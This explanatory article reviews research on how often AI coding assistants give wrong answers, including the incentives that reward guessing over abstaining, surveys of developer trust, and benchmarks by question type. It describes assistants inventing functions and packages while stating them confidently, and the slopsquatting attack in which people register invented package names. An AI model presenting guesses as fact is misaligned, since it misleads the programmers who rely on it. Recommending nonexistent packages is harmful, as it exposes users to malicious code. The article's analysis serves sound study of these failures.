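# How reliable chat assistants are in professional software engineering, and how far to trust them

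## What programmers use chat assistants for, and why the assistants make things up

A chat assistant is a language model that a programmer instructs in conversation. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot, which programmers use in a web browser, a code editor or a terminal. Programmers ask them how a library works, paste in error messages, and have them write functions and tests. Since about 2025 many programmers have also used coding agents, which are assistants that can read a project's files, edit the code and run commands on their own. Both kinds are right often enough to be useful every day, but their wrong answers sound as fluent and confident as their right ones. This happens partly because of how the models work and partly because of how AI companies test them.

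### How an assistant produces an answer

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each possible token (a word or part of one) comes next. The assistant picks a probable token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. No step in this process looks anything up, so the assistant produces the name of a function the same way it produces any other word.

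The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the company trains the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text, including a lot of code. In post-training, the company adjusts the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, largely by reinforcing answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly.

The model can draw only on its training and its context, which is the conversation so far and any files, logs or search results included with it. If a programmer pastes in an error message but leaves out the configuration file behind it, the answer will be about a typical configuration file, because the actual one isn't in the context.

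A chatbot in a browser works from what the programmer pastes, plus search results if it has a search tool. A coding agent gathers its own context by opening files and running tests, and the output of every command becomes text for the next step. If an agent writes a call to a function that does not exist and then runs the program, the error message is added to its context and it can try again. A chatbot's user runs into the same error later, without the chatbot having seen it. The agent's advantage is limited to mistakes that produce an error message in code it runs.

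### Hallucinations and other wrong answers

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but has made up. Suppose a programmer asks how to load a settings file in Python, and the assistant recommends `json.load_file("settings.json")`. Python's `json` module has no such function. The real one is `json.load`, which needs a file that the program has already opened. The invented name sounds plausible, so a reader can easily miss the error.

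Now suppose the programmer asks for the ten newest entries in a log and gets `sorted(entries, key=lambda e: e.time)[:10]`. Everything in that line exists, and it runs, but it returns the ten *oldest* entries because `sorted` puts the smallest value first. The error is bad reasoning rather than invention. It is easier to miss than the made-up function, which stops the program the first time the line runs, because the log query returns a plausible list. Other answers are wrong because they are out of date or solve a different problem from the one the programmer has.

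Researchers often use "hallucination" more loosely to mean any plausible falsehood, which would include the log query. The best-known explanation of why models hallucinate uses the word in this wider sense.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divided the problem in two: pretraining produces errors, and post-training fails to remove them because the tests reward guessing. (Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.)

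In pretraining, the model learns from a vast number of fluent sentences, with no labels marking any of them false. This is enough for it to learn things that follow a pattern, so large models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. But some facts have no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares learning them to labelling photos of pets with the pets' birthdays, where skill at recognising cats and dogs doesn't help.

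The paper makes this precise by comparing two tasks, producing a valid statement and recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which the authors assume to be entirely true, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues then proved that

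error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when recognising) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at that cut-off. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is about 0.005. The last term is small after ordinary pretraining because the training objective pushes it towards zero. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, and gets nearly half wrong in the recognition test, must get nearly all of them wrong when it generates answers.

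As a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should still get Einstein's right, because that one appears many times. The rule works because the share of facts seen once estimates the share never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

The paper's examples are birthdays and dissertation titles, but code seems to have the same mix of regular patterns and arbitrary facts. Python's syntax is regular and endlessly repeated, like spelling. Whether an obscure library calls a function `load_file` or `read_file` is arbitrary, like a birthday. If the argument carries over to code, made-up names should be most common in little-used packages and recent versions.

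Some errors instead occur because the model is poorly suited to the task, and better models do remove these. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the individual letters hard to identify. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D.

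Even so, a finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never do so. Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain in the same way. They argue that it mostly has not because AI companies tune their models to do well on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while a blank always scores zero, so a model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

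Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the authors examined give no credit for "I don't know". One is SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real bugs from the code-hosting site GitHub. A fix counts only if it passes the project's tests, so a model that says it could not find the cause scores the same as one that confidently patches the wrong file.

Kalai and colleagues propose to put a price on wrong answers and print it in the instructions. The test names a threshold t, tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducts t/(1−t) points for a mistake. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

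p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence, on the assumption that 80% confidence really does mean being right 80% of the time.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
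| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, evidently a slip, since its formula gives 3.) Under the scoring in the top row, a model always does better to answer, but under the scoring in the bottom row, even a model that is 80% sure does better to abstain.

Two OpenAI models from 2025, both since superseded, show how much the scoring rule matters. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model is two percentage points more accurate. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the older model scores −51 over a hundred questions and the newer one scores −4. Any penalty above about 0.04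 points per wrong answer puts the newer model ahead.

The pretraining half of Kalai and colleagues' account is a theorem that holds for any base model on its stated assumptions, while the post-training half is an argument from incentives. They did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less, and benchmark scores are only one of the pressures on a commercial model. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who grade answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so the training also rewards confidence directly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds a third explanation, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be correct on every possible input, though the proof does not rule out a model that abstains. The explanations are compatible, and at least the first two describe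 pressures that would make a model more likely to guess.

Searching the web does not fully solve the problem either. Search supplies facts the model lacked, but when it turns up nothing useful, ordinary grading still favours a guess over a blank. Telling a model to abstain may not be enough. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They leave open how well existing models would keep to a stated confidence threshold. For a programmer, the absence of an "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that an answer has any basis.

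### What programmers ask for

The largest regular source on how programmers use these tools is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Among respondents who use AI, 66% use coding agents and 63% use chatbots, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). These figures total well over 100%, so many of them use both.

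The share of respondents using agents at work rose from 31% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 59% in April 2026, according to its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), though the later figure comes from a smaller interim poll. Daily use rose from 14% to 37% between the same two polls, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Agents and chat assistants are hard to separate in these surveys. When Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked people who used or built agents which ready-made "agents, copilots or assistants" they had tried, the most common answer was ChatGPT, at 82%.

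In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of AI users generate code in areas they already know, and 61% use AI for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the ones that serve real customers. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a digest of the same survey by the consultancy Ardan Labs, adds that 59% use AI for straightforward technical questions, 58% for writing or improving tests, and 50% for finding their way around an unfamiliar codebase. These additional figures are best treated as approximate, because the digest's figures for familiar code and debugging are two or three points higher than Stack Overflow's.

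One would expect this pattern from people who know the answers can be wrong. In familiar code, the programmer can often spot a mistake by reading. While debugging, the programmer can usually tell that a fix has failed because the bug comes back. In production, the first sign of a wrong answer may be an outage.

### How far programmers trust the output

In 2026 Stack Overflow asked respondents how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow. Fewer than half of them (14,304) answered.

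| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow added up the first four rows, reported that 87% of respondents have some level of trust in AI output, and called this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, because the question changed. In 2025 it asked about trust in the *accuracy* of the output, with answers from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", and 33% trusted it while 46% distrusted it. The rest gave none of the four answers that Stack Overflow published, and were presumably neutral. The 2026 question dropped the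 word "accuracy", added agents, and offered answers that each name a condition. A programmer who uses an assistant all day and checks every line might well have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 she would naturally choose the first row and be counted in the 87%, even though her opinion hadn't changed.

The 31% is also odd. The 2025 results page gives 33%, while Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29% for the same year. Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) does include a 31% figure, but it is the share of respondents who were *skeptical* of AI accuracy. The 2024 and 2025 surveys worded the trust question the same way, and the share expressing trust fell from 43% to 33% between them. We can't tell from these numbers whether it has since recovered.

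The 2025 survey also asked what annoys people about AI tools, and respondents could choose more than one answer. The most common complaint, chosen by 66%, was answers that are "almost right, but not quite". The extra time it takes to debug AI-generated code was chosen by 45%. Both complaints fit the log query better than the made-up function.

The survey does not draw a random sample. Anyone can take it, and Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes. In its notes on the 2025 edition, Stack Overflow (2025) acknowledged that its most engaged users were more likely to see the invitation. The survey software is also unavailable in several countries, including Iran and Cuba, according to Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers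 only)!* (2026). Programmers who now take every question to an assistant have little reason to visit the site and are probably under-represented. Stack Overflow also has a financial interest in the subject, since it sells human-verified answers to AI companies.

Average trust also depends on who answers the survey. In a smaller Stack Overflow poll, reported in the company's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly AI users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, against 38% of daily users. If weekly users become daily users, or sceptics stop responding, average trust can rise even if the tools don't change.

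Developers' complaints give a very different picture from opinion surveys. Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, studied the public issue tracker where users of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, report faults and request features. They gathered 43,806 issues from January 2021 to June 2026 that mentioned AI terms, and a classifier narrowed these to 25,227 that were likely to be about AI. In the sample they labelled by hand, hallucination was the theme of 2.4% of the issues that the classifier had kept. Bug fixing accounted for 49.1%, much of it chats that hang and agents that fail to run, and productivity, including billing and quotas, accounted for 20.7%.

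The 2.4% is a share of 169 issues, not 25,000, or about four issues. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 6%. A single annotator assigned the labels with help from an AI tool.

The larger problem is that people use a product's issue tracker to report things its engineers can repair, such as a failed sign-in or a frozen chat window. An editor's engineers cannot repair a function name that a language model made up, so a programmer who notices one corrects the line and carries on, while one who doesn't notice has nothing to report. Some cases may also have been counted under other headings, since several of the largest groups of issues were vague reports that Copilot had failed somehow. Rumriankit and colleagues treat issue trackers and surveys as complementary and warn against substituting one for the other.

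## Which programming questions assistants answer well and which badly

How often an assistant is wrong depends heavily on the question. *CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models of the time got 70% to 83% of Stack Overflow-style questions right, but fully solved at most 16.5% of the problems users had raised in recent open-source projects. Four properties of a question help explain a gap this large, and a programmer can judge all four before asking.

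### Sorting a question before asking it

How well an assistant answers a programming question depends partly on whether the answer is public. Thousands of web pages explain how to parse a date in Python, so the answer appears many times in a model's training data. An assistant asked why a particular company's billing job skips customers who signed up on 29 February has no such pages to draw on, and unless the programmer supplies the code, it can only describe how such bugs usually arise.

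Assistants are also less reliable on recent changes to software, because a model's training text ends at a cut-off date, often long before the model's release. Among the models that Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested for *HALLUHARD*, the gap between cut-off and release ranged from about three months (GPT-5.2) to fourteen (GPT-5-nano), and the training text gets older for as long as people use the model. If a library changed its interface after the cut-off, an assistant that doesn't search the web will describe the old interface and give no sign that the description is out of date.

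Assistants also answer better when many people use the language or library, because the web has more examples of it. Python, for instance, has far more users and online examples than Elixir, a language used mostly for servers. The number of examples matters most for arbitrary details such as function names.

Finally, the answer may depend on one project's code, whether or not that code is public. The source of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, is public, and most models have probably trained on it. But the value a variable holds at some line of PyTorch may depend on how several files interact, and probably no one has written that down.

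The type of question also gives a fair idea of which errors to look out for. Assistants may invent names when asked about obscure libraries, use old interfaces when asked about recent releases, and reason badly or misread the problem when asked about project code.

### Answers to Stack Overflow questions

The best-known error rate for programming answers is now more than three years old. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from the site to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found at least one error in 52% of the answers. They balanced the sample by type of question, number of views, and whether the question was posted before or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources, which took about 216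 hours.

The table gives the kinds of error. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several kinds.

| Kind of error | Example | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual (misunderstands the question) | Asked how to use public and private members in C++, explains the benefits of encapsulation | 54% |
| Factual (states something false) | Recommends a function that does not solve the problem, or links to a page that does not exist | 36% |
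| Code (the example does not work) | A loop whose condition can never be true | 28% |
| Terminology (uses a wrong term) | Labels Python code as Perl | 12% |

The most common failure was misreading the question. In one case, a web developer posted the code for a page whose file upload area was not working. ChatGPT suggested checking file paths and cross-site security settings, but a human answered that the upload field needed an id. Where the code was at fault, the cause was faulty logic in 48% of cases and a wrong or invented function or library in 39%. Only 2% were syntax errors, so the code nearly always looked right.

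ChatGPT did worse on obscure questions and on recent ones. It made errors on 58% of the least-viewed questions, compared with 45% of the most-viewed, and on 58% of questions from after its release, compared with 47% of those from before. Its error rate did not differ significantly between conceptual, how-to and debugging questions.

The 52% was always a harsh figure, and it no longer describes current assistants. An answer counted as wrong if a single statement in it was wrong, so some of the answers marked wrong would still have solved the user's problem. A third of the questions came from the least-viewed tenth of the site and had 42 views each on average, against nearly 29,000 for the popular ones. ChatGPT therefore did best on the questions that people look up most. More importantly, GPT-3.5 answered in one go without searching the web or running code, and much stronger models have since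 replaced it. The 70% to 83% that Kim and colleagues give for 2025 models is the nearest recent equivalent, although the questions and grading were different.

Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers to judge ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. The answers were to eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had got wrong. The participants could run the code and search the web, apart from Stack Overflow, yet they overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

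The study had only twelve participants, eleven of them students. They had roughly two minutes for each answer, so professionals with more time might well do better. But the model's age doesn't fully explain the result, because seven participants said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them, and newer assistants' explanations are at least as fluent.

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, compared the same generation of ChatGPT with LLaMA-2-7b, a small Meta model that people can run on their own computers. They measured how closely each model's text resembled the accepted answer. ChatGPT's text was closer, and both models had most trouble with questions about frameworks and libraries.

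Similarity to the accepted answer is a poor measure of correctness. In Kabir and colleagues' sample, 78% of ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent with the accepted one, but only 52% contained an error, so at least 26% were different and still correct. The difficulty that assistants have with frameworks and libraries is more informative, because it fits the account of arbitrary names given above and because two quite different models shared it.

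Da Silva and colleagues also found that posting on Stack Overflow fell across all topics within a year of ChatGPT's release. Models learn about new libraries partly from such posts, so their disadvantage on recent topics may grow. *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) includes a separate test, built from the site's newest questions, to measure how well models answer them.

### Less common languages and libraries

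For the coding part of their test, Fan and colleagues wrote 200 questions, split evenly among Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, which machines in a cluster use to keep each other up to date. Another model played the user and asked a follow-up question after each answer until the conversation had three answers.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any one of these:

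- a command to install a package or version that does not exist
- an import of a package or function that does not exist
- a call to a made-up function, or to a real function with a made-up argument

For example, `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` counts, because the Python library pandas is real but has no such function. One such error is enough, however long the answer. Pure errors of logic don't count, so the log query that returned the oldest entries would have passed. The judge was GPT-5-mini with web search. Fan and colleagues compared the automatic judgements with human ones for the legal and research questions, but report no such comparison for coding.

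| Share of answers with a hallucination | Python | R | Scala | Elixir | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 11.3% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 30.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% | 35.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 22.0% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.3% | 21.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 31.7% |
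| DeepSeek-Chat | 48.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.7% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 84.7% | 71.0% |

Python had the lowest hallucination rate outright in 15 of the 17 configurations tested. The difference between 11.3% and 18.0% in the top row is only about 10 answers out of 150, which could be luck, but a pattern across so many models is hard to attribute to chance. The gap between languages is also much larger in weaker models. GPT-5-nano hallucinated 28 percentage points more often in Elixir than in Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 only about 3 points more often. A programmer working in a less common language therefore has more to gain from using a strong model.

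These rates don't measure how often everyday answers contain made-up names. Fan and colleagues wanted a test that the best models would still fail, because models were already scoring near the maximum on older ones. Asking for five obscure libraries also encourages a model to pad the list. The newest models they tested date from December 2025. Later ones probably do better, since the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-5 without extended reasoning to 36.8% for GPT-5.2, released four months later.

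Hallucinations became rarer over the three turns of a coding conversation. In the legal, medical and research conversations they became more common, partly because models repeated their own false citations. Fan and colleagues think coding conversations improved because the questions narrowed, from something like "build X" to "fix this function". They didn't test the breadth of a question separately from its place in the conversation, so this is a guess. If it's right, a programmer can get the same benefit in the first turn by starting with a narrow question.

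### Questions about one project's code

Most Stack Overflow questions can be answered without seeing a particular project. A typical one from StackEval asks when to use private instance methods in Java interfaces. For *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that make sense only inside a particular project, so they took them from code reviews on GitHub, in which one programmer comments on another's proposed change. A language model picked out suitable comments and rephrased them as questions, and three of the authors had to agree on each. This produced 15 questions from 13 projects, five each in Java, Python and C++.

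Project code can change the right answer, as in one question about a C++ `map`, which stores values under keys. A program can look up a value with `[]` or with `at`. The textbook difference is that `[]` adds a missing key, while `at` reports an error. This program never looks up a missing key, but the lookup is inside a method marked `const`, which may not modify the object, so the compiler would reject `[]`. A full answer gets 7 points. An answer that only gave the textbook difference and warned about missing keys would get 3 at most, although it might do well on Stack Overflow.

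Every answer started with full marks and lost points for mistakes, more for a false statement than for an omission. Each marking scheme took an average of 12 hours to write and refine. Three of the authors marked all the answers by hand after finding that language models were less reliable markers.

Mohammed and colleagues put each question three times to 20 models, most of them from 2025. The average score was 60%, and the best model, Grok 4, scored 69%. But most of those points were partial credit. Only Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 got as many as two of the 15 questions completely right on all three attempts, and no other model managed more than one. On average, models hallucinated in 58.3% of their answers. Grok 4 did so on 6 questions, the fewest of any model, and o3, which had one of the best overall scores, on 10. ("Hallucination" here includes false statements about the project as well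 as invented names, so the figure isn't comparable with Fan and colleagues' rates.)

Fifteen questions are too few to rank the models. If they were a random sample of project questions, o3's true hallucination rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 85% and Grok 4's anywhere from 20% to 64%. Mohammed and colleagues found no significant difference between Grok 4 and the next twelve models. Models also scored higher on how library code behaves in a project (63.7%) than on how the project's own code behaves (55.0%), as one would expect, but this comparison uses only five questions of one sort and four of the other. Testing more models on the same 15 questions wouldn't resolve this uncertainty.

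A set this small can still show that a problem exists. Twenty models from eight providers had trouble with ordinary questions that reviewers had asked about well-known projects, and the careful marking leaves little doubt that the errors were real. Mohammed and colleagues established the right answers by writing and testing a small runnable version of each piece of code. A programmer can often do the same, or tell a coding agent to do it.

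### Problems in recent projects

*CodeAssistBench* is much larger. Kim and colleagues collected 3,286 GitHub issues tagged "question" from 214 projects in seven programming languages, and tested models on a sample of 544. GitHub issues are public threads in which users report problems or ask for help. The model under test plays the project's maintainer, a second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, and a third judges whether the conversation met all the needs the real user had expressed.

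In one issue, the user wanted to move an app and its Cloudflare proxy to different ports to avoid clashes with other apps. GPT-4.1 mini explained how to change the app's port and added that the proxy's port didn't need to be exposed. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave an incomplete answer. The correct answer depends on how that particular app uses its proxy, so general knowledge of ports isn't enough.

The models fully solved between 7.2% and 16.5% of issues from projects created after their training cut-offs. Kim and colleagues compare the 16.5% with 25.7% for projects of any age. In JavaScript the best score fell from 44% on projects of any age to 15.4% on recent ones. These figures count only complete solutions, and about 30% of the answers to recent issues were partly right.

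The exact percentages deserve some caution. When two engineers checked 310 answers, they agreed with each other on the verdict 75% of the time. The automatic judge agreed with one of them 66% of the time and with the other 56%. People also tend to open an issue only after the documentation hasn't solved their problem, so these questions are presumably harder than average. Neither the disagreement over verdicts nor the harder questions come close to explaining the drop from above 70% on Stack Overflow-style questions.

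Kim and colleagues investigated why recent projects are harder by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 build a small new project around each of 50 recent problems. The bugs stayed the same, but the projects used language and library versions from before the tested model's cut-off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 74% of these, compared with 11.3% of the real recent issues. Kim and colleagues conclude that out-of-date knowledge is the main cause.

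That conclusion seems too strong. The rebuilt projects were also smaller and better documented than the originals, and a model from the same family as the tested one had written them. If out-of-date knowledge were the main obstacle, the score on projects of any age should have been close to 74%, since most of them presumably use libraries that the models know, but it was 25.7%. The size and untidiness of real projects probably matter at least as much as their age.

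Newer models have improved slowly on these issues. On a subset of 149, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 12, while Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each solved 18, or 12.1%. *ReConMem* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported higher scores, but they aren't comparable with the Claude scores because the issues and the judge differ. It tested Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, on 268 issues from a newer release of the benchmark. The model solved 23.5% when it saw the full conversation and 27.6% when a separate memory system chose what it saw. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) used another version of the benchmark, with 135 tasks. Neither the Claude scores nor the Qwen scores are good evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

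In a sample that Kim and colleagues sorted by subject, about 29% of issues concerned program logic and almost as many concerned the user's set-up, such as configuration, build tools and file paths. Set-up questions depend on the user's machine as well as the project, so the user has more to paste in. The study also found that conversations that ended with a right answer usually took two or three turns, while those that ended with a wrong one tended to run a turn or two longer. A fourth round of corrections is therefore a mild warning that the assistant won't reach a right answer.

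### Web search and supplied text

Web search should help when an answer is public but the model hasn't learned it. On Fan and colleagues' coding questions, search cut GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate from 32.2% to 15.8%, but Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. That rise is about 20 answers in 600, which is small enough to be chance.

Fan and colleagues don't explain the difference. Search lowered Opus's rate from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions, so perhaps Opus searched less often when the question was about code. The judge, an OpenAI model with web search, may also have been quicker to confirm packages that another OpenAI model had found in the same way. Both explanations are guesses. In practice, an assistant with a search tool may not have looked up the thing that matters.

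A link in the answer doesn't prove the answer is correct either. On the research questions, with search switched on, GPT-5.2-thinking gave a reference that failed the check for only 6.4% of its claims, but for 51.6% of its claims the cited source didn't fully support the claim. Similar figures for links to software documentation don't seem to exist, but it's worth opening the linked page and looking for the function by name.

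When the answer lies in the project, the programmer has to supply the relevant text, but supplying more text does not always improve the answer. Yang and colleagues also used a test in which a model holds a conversation of about 50 turns on a Python project, including some distracting material, and then has to write functions that follow what the user said along the way. They compared seven ways of giving the model that history, and the table shows three: the whole conversation, only the five earlier exchanges most similar to the current request, and a selection made by their own memory system, which links notes from the conversation to the code they refer to. Each figure is the share of functions that passed their tests when the relevant information was close together in the conversation.

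| Model | Full history | Five similar exchanges | Notes linked to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 35.0% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.8% | 25.6% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 13.8% | 16.9% | 38.1% |

Both kinds of selection in the table beat the full history with all three models. For GPT-5 mini the difference was small, and the simple method beat the elaborate one. For the other two models, careful selection raised the score to roughly three times that of the full history or more. But two general-purpose memory systems in the same test, LD-Agent and Mem0, scored below the full history with every model. Fifty turns is a long conversation and these are not the strongest models, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. Still, the result supports starting a new conversation for a new problem and pasting in the two or three files that matter, along with the exact error message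 and version numbers.

### What to check first

The table lists common kinds of question and the errors that the evidence suggests are most likely in answers to each. The checks were chosen because they are quick, and they are only a first step.

| Kind of question | Example | Likely error | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task in a popular language | Group a list of orders by customer in Python | Faulty logic, or an answer to a slightly different question | Run it on a small input with a known result |
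| Less common language or library | Read a sensor over Bluetooth in Elixir | Invented package, function or argument | Find each name in the official documentation |
| Request for recommendations | Name five libraries for a task | Invented entries to fill the list | Look up every entry in the package registry |
| Recent release | Use a feature that a framework added last month | Instructions for an older version | Compare the installed version with the release notes |
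| Behaviour of one project's code | Can this variable be empty here? | A textbook answer that ignores the surrounding code | Read the lines the answer relies on, or write a small test |
| Set-up and configuration | Why does the build fail only on the server? | Advice for a typical set-up | Compare the advice with the actual configuration files |
| Cause of a bug | Why does this total come out wrong? | A fix to the wrong part of the code | Reproduce the bug, apply the fix and try again |

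## Checking that packages, functions and versions exist

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the developer and blogger Willison (2025) argues that invented names are the least harmful mistakes in code because the program stops with an error when it reaches one. Running the program is therefore a fact check, which readers of ordinary prose don't have. Willison worries more about mistakes that raise no error, such as the log query that returned the oldest entries.

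Running the code exposes an invented function, provided that the line calling it runs. An invented function in the code that handles a failed payment can go unnoticed until a payment fails. Running the code is not a safe way to check packages, because installing the wrong one can do harm before the program runs.

A package is reusable code that a programmer installs by name from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews first uploads. If an assistant invents a package and nobody has published one under that name, the installation fails harmlessly. But an attacker can ask an assistant thousands of programming questions, collect the invented names, and publish malicious packages under them. When a programmer later gets one of those names from an assistant and installs the package, no error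 appears, and the installation can run the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after "slop" (careless AI output) and typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular names.

In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido carried out the first half of the attack, without malicious intent, by registering an npm package name that coding agents kept inventing. The name was react-codeshift, a blend of the real react-codemod and jscodeshift. Within weeks 237 GitHub repositories had downloaded the package, according to a news article by 張 (2026), *幽靈依賴*. Other researchers have since registered invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*.

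### How often assistants invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Half the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and the other half were tasks a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages.

A program's import lines don't always identify the packages it needs, because they name modules, and a module's name can differ from its package's. For instance, a program that uses the package `opencv-python` contains the line `import cv2`. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected package names in three ways. They took names from any install commands in the answer, showed the code to the model that wrote it and asked which packages it needed, and asked the model which packages the original task called for. They counted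 a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list in January 2024.

Of 2.23 million package names that the models generated, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models, all of them versions of OpenAI's GPT, and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%.

An attacker who registers an invented package name needs models to produce that name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%, so an invented name tends either to recur consistently or not to recur at all. They also found that 81% of the invented names came from only one model. This limits how many people an attacker can reach with one name, but it also makes a blocklist of known inventions a poor defence, because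 a new model will add its own names to the 205,474 the study found.

Those models are long out of date. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The first three columns of figures show the share of package names that did not exist, and the last shows the share of answers with at least one such name.

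| Model | Python names | JavaScript names | All names | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per name but the lowest per answer, because 31.5% of its answers contained no usable code. About 3.1% of its answers with usable code named an invented package. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result.

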